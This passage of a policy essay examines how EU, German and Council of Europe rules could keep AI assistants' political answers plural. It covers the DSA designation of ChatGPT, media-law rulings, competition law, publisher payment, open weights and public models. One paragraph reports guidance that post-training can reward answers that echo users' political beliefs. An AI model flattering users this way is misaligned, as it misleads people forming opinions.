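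Another part of the Act covers AI systems intended to influence elections or people's votes. Providers of these systems will have to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, although the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Because the rules depend on the system's intended purpose, they would apply to a party's campaign chatbot but not to a general assistant that people ask about an election.

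### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", apparently making it the first chatbot in this group. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Google Search has been in the group since 2023, so these duties already apply to its AI Overviews.

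The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that many conversations involve no web search, and that it remains open whether the duties cover those. This matters for political questions because ChatGPT may answer one, such as whether wealth taxes work, from its training alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too.

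Media pluralism is one of the risks the law lists. OpenAI must examine how its service affects pluralism, civic discourse and elections, take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm pluralism by taking readers away from news sites.

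These duties could come close to a balance duty. OpenAI might measure how many views its answers cover and treat low coverage as a risk, and it would then have to address ChatGPT's answers about the land tax. But the law doesn't require that measure, and OpenAI could measure only the range of publishers that ChatGPT cites. If the Commission insisted on coverage of opinions, it would be a political executive judging answers about laws that it proposes itself. The German judges would not accept this for broadcasters. Access to data is therefore probably the more valuable part of the law for pluralism, since it lets outsiders discover an omission without giving officials control over the answer.

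### Protection for media companies

The European Media Freedom Act protects journalism from governments and from platforms. Under Article 18, a media company can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and publishes no AI-generated content without human review. The platform must then normally give its reasons and allow time for a reply before it restricts the company's content for breaking the platform's rules.

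OpenAI does not have to offer this procedure for ChatGPT, because Article 18 binds only very large platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The procedure would not help newspapers much anyway, because it protects their articles from removal, and an assistant can draw readers away from an article by summarising it without removing it.

### How German regulators treat AI answers

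Germany's media treaty has regulated media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, since 2020. Large ones must publish the main criteria they use to select and rank content. They also may not discriminate against journalistic services whose visibility they strongly influence, for example by quietly departing from their published criteria to rank one newspaper lower. These duties govern how intermediaries treat sources but do not require the sources, taken together, to represent every opinion.

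The German state media authorities in Berlin-Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia began proceedings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity, heise online's *AI Overviews* reports. On 14 July 2026 ZAK, the joint commission of the country's 14 state media authorities, decided that German media law covers both companies' AI services (Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*). The law applies to chatbots when they generate answers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable*.

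ZAK treats these answers as the provider's own content, much as Oster and Busch had argued in their legal opinion. The Decoder reports that the regulators therefore believe the EU's liability exemption for other people's content does not apply. This makes it easier to hold Google responsible for a false sentence. A Munich court had already issued a temporary injunction after an AI summary wrongly linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026).

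The same classification makes the ban on discrimination harder to apply, because the ban governs how a service selects and displays other people's journalism, and Google writes this text itself. The regulators can still apply the ban to the page around the answer, and they accuse Google of using its summaries to make links to journalistic sources less prominent. German law can therefore deal with a false claim or a hard-to-find link, but a true and well-sourced answer that leaves out the land tax seems to break no rule.

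Regulators also lack investigative tools. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) asked for the power to investigate intermediaries on its own initiative and for a requirement that companies disclose the facts. Without these, a regulator can hardly tell whether a newspaper fell in the ranking because of its quality or its politics. The authority also wants the rule that keeps media free from state control to cover intermediaries, which would prevent a government from gaining control of a large AI assistant.

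The states may soon go further. In October 2025 their broadcasting commission, the Rundfunkkommission (2025), named ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews in its key points for reform and called for AI services to take responsibility as services relevant to public opinion. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported in September 2026 that the states were planning a new treaty to regulate providers of AI-based information systems.

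### What the Council of Europe recommends

The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has drawn up a treaty on AI. States that ratify it must seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The treaty lets each state choose how to do this and imposes no direct duties on companies.

The Council of Europe's non-binding *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes into more detail. It divides a chatbot into three layers: the base model, the tool that post-training makes out of it, and the product that people use. Problems arise in the base model when some languages and cultures hardly appear in the training text. In post-training, developers may reward answers that please users, so that the model repeats users' political beliefs back to them. The product can then reinforce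 this by remembering earlier conversations. This division would help a legislature decide whom to regulate, because a deployer can switch off a chatbot's memory but cannot change what the base model learned.

The guidance note advises governments to set up independent observatories with permanent facilities for testing AI systems, and to publish the findings. An observatory could report every month how often each assistant named the land tax when asked about taxing the wealthy. It could not order a company to change anything, so a government would gain far less by capturing it than by capturing a regulator. But a company could ignore it, unless bad results drove customers away.

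A second document, a recommendation on media pluralism online, may cover viewpoints more fully. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2026), a committee of experts has until the end of 2027 to draft it, and the first full draft is due in December 2026. Elda Brogi is one of the two main drafters. The outline covers generative AI tools as well as platforms, and the committee is seeking both structural and behavioural remedies. Representatives of the member states asked above all for the public to be able to find general interest media, including public broadcasters.

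### Competition law and limits on concentration

Competition rules most directly address the concern of the Italian court, which refused to accept balanced programmes as a substitute for limits on ownership. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids Google from favouring its own services in search results and requires it to share some search data with rival search engines. The Act doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could apply to OpenAI through ChatGPT's search function if OpenAI meets the Act's thresholds.

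The best argument for these rules is that nobody has to know what a fair answer about taxes contains to apply them. They would also survive in American courts more easily than any duty on content. Brogi and Albanesi add the political argument that when the few companies that control public communication also have close ties to those in power, concentration threatens editorial independence as well as prices.

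However, the usual tools work poorly for AI. Merger control stops a company from buying its rivals, but ChatGPT grew mainly by attracting users. If a court split OpenAI in two, both halves would start with a copy of the same model and leave out the same views. A cap on market share, like the Italian limit on television networks, would be even harder to enforce. Italy could order a network to stop using its frequencies, but a government that capped ChatGPT would have to turn people away from a service they had chosen.

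Rules that prevent a company from using its power in one market to gain power in another are more promising. A regulator could stop Google from making Gemini the default on Android phones, or from placing its own answers above other websites' pages. The German judges had a similar worry in 1986, when local newspaper monopolies wanted to enter broadcasting. The Council of Europe's guidance note suggests another target, the base models. It finds the most concentration there, where a few companies hold the computing power, data and skilled staff, and less among the companies that adapt those models.

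### Prominence for reliable journalism

Several European countries require smart television makers to make public service channels easy to find. An equivalent rule for AI assistants would put links to recognised news organisations at the top of answers to political questions. Ledger's *Reform of AVMSD* (2026) proposes changing the EU's audiovisual rules for platforms that give access to media content. According to MLex's *EU media rules need rethink as platforms reshape access to content* (2026), the aim is stronger protection for broadcasters and other media, with clearer rules on access and prominence. The project's supporters included MediaForEurope (the Berlusconi family's television group), two media regulators and TikTok. Broadcasters would profit from such rules, which is a reason to check the arguments but not to dismiss them.

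A linked interview lets a trade union make its own case for a wealth tax. This gives the union something like the place in the medium that the Italian court demanded, which a balanced answer cannot provide.

But somebody has to decide which outlets deserve the links, and a government would be tempted to choose friendly ones. The European Media Freedom Act offers a way to avoid this by letting media companies declare that they meet the standards and civil society groups report those that don't. Brogi and Albanesi value this procedure because the state does not award the status. The platform can still reject a declaration, so some of the power moves to the company whose influence the rule is meant to limit.

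Links also do nothing for people who don't open them. They would read only the assistant's own text, with or without the land tax.

### Payment to publishers

Payment rules are meant to sustain the journalism that assistants draw on, so that users still have other sources for views that a model leaves out. Some governments support the idea. Luxembourg, Spain and Ukraine lead an international working group that discussed AI's effect on the finances of public interest media at its June 2026 meeting (Forum on Information and Democracy's *How AI is harming public interest media’s sustainability*).

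One approach is to let publishers withhold their content from AI products, which puts them in a position to ask for payment. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI summaries in its search engine. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that the authority wanted to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations.

The Austrian journalist Bretschneider (2026), in *Denn das ist alles nur geklaut …*, doubts that the threat to refuse is credible, because publishers that refuse disappear from the most visible part of the results. This hurts regional and specialist media most, as they have fewer other ways to reach readers. The Council of Europe's guidance note makes a related criticism, that the licensing deals publishers have already signed are often secret and favour large publishers from large markets.

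Publishers' refusals could even make an assistant's answers less balanced. If most conservative newspapers kept their articles out and most left-leaning ones did not, the assistant would have fewer conservative arguments to draw on.

A levy would avoid some of these problems. Brogi and Albanesi suggest taxing digital services or online advertising and spending part of the revenue on public interest journalism. Small publishers would not have to negotiate with Google, and nobody would have to work out which article contributed to which answer. But whoever distributes the money could reward friendly newspapers. The German rules on freedom from the state would call for an independent body or a fixed formula, such as a payment for each journalist employed.

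### Open weights

Open weights reduce the cost of entry, because a trade union can retrain an existing model to argue its case. That cost worried the German court in 1961. Open weights also help auditors, since a downloaded model doesn't change between tests.

A retrained model still carries much of what its original developer put into it. For example, Alibaba's open model Qwen3 has systematic refusals that a union might have to undo before it could use the model. The Council of Europe's guidance note adds that some open models are not properly vetted or maintained. Open weights also do not give the union an audience.

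Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. A legislature could respond by requiring publication, but it would have to weigh pluralism against the risk that people use powerful models to cause harm.

### A public alternative

A publicly funded model would follow the remedy the German court preferred for a market it did not trust. A public body would train a model, or adapt an open one, and answer to a council like those of the public broadcasters. The law creating that body could impose a full balance duty on it. Switzerland took a first step in September 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with open weights and documented training data.

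The main attraction is that no private company would lose any freedom, so most free-speech objections would no longer apply. People who wanted a full account of how to tax the wealthy would have at least one assistant required to give it.

They would also have to use it, and unlike German public television in 1986, a public assistant would start with no audience. Cost is another obstacle. If a leading training run soon costs a billion dollars, one run would take about a tenth of the almost €9 billion that Germany's broadcasting fee raises each year. A tenth of the fee is €1.84 a month per household, more than twice the 86-cent increase that once went before the Constitutional Court.

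A public body could spend much less by connecting an open model to the public broadcasters' archives. Helberger and colleagues recommend a broader approach that favours open datasets, decentralisation and interoperable systems over scale. Open datasets may be the best value of these. If a public institution digitised Finnish parliamentary debates, party programmes and union pamphlets, every developer could train on them, though none would be obliged to. The commercial assistants people already use might then improve as well.

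### Would enough different models make balance unnecessary?

If people could choose among a conservative assistant, a socialist one and several that aimed at neutrality, as they choose among newspapers, a balance duty on each would add little and would erase the differences between them. Without such a duty, no authority would have to decide which views of the wealth tax deserved space. This is a strong argument, and both the NIT judgment and American law are compatible with it.

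User-choice rules would make it more realistic for people to choose among assistants. They could require that phones and browsers offer a list of assistants during set-up instead of a single default, and that companies let people take their data with them. The Council of Europe observed in December 2025 that users could not smoothly transfer their conversation history from one AI product to another, which ties them to the first one they choose. Brogi and Albanesi describe "algorithmic pluralism", in which a company offers several ways of selecting content within a single service. For an assistant, one of these could be a setting in which it always names the main alternatives.

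A choice of models helps only if the models differ, and the leading ones are trained on similar text, lean the same way in tests and omit some of the same things. Developers have little incentive to make their models more distinct. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to avoid taking sides, and the US government wants to buy only neutral ones.

The leading assistants sound alike partly because of similar training and partly because their developers want to sell one product to everybody. Training need not stay similar, however. Models take up other positions when instructed to, and anyone can retrain an open model, so a political party or a newspaper could technically build a convincing socialist or conservative assistant.

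An auditor could test whether the diversity is real by putting the same questions to all the widely used assistants and recording which views at least one of them presents. The German court's treatment of private channels in 1986 suggests that regulators could then presume that a sufficient number of assistants provides balance, unless they formally found that a significant view was missing from all of them. In that case, every assistant would have to include it.

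Most people would still rely on one or two assistants, and an assistant that claims to be neutral gives its users no reason to look for a second opinion. A developer that relied on market diversity would therefore also have to tell users which way its model leans.
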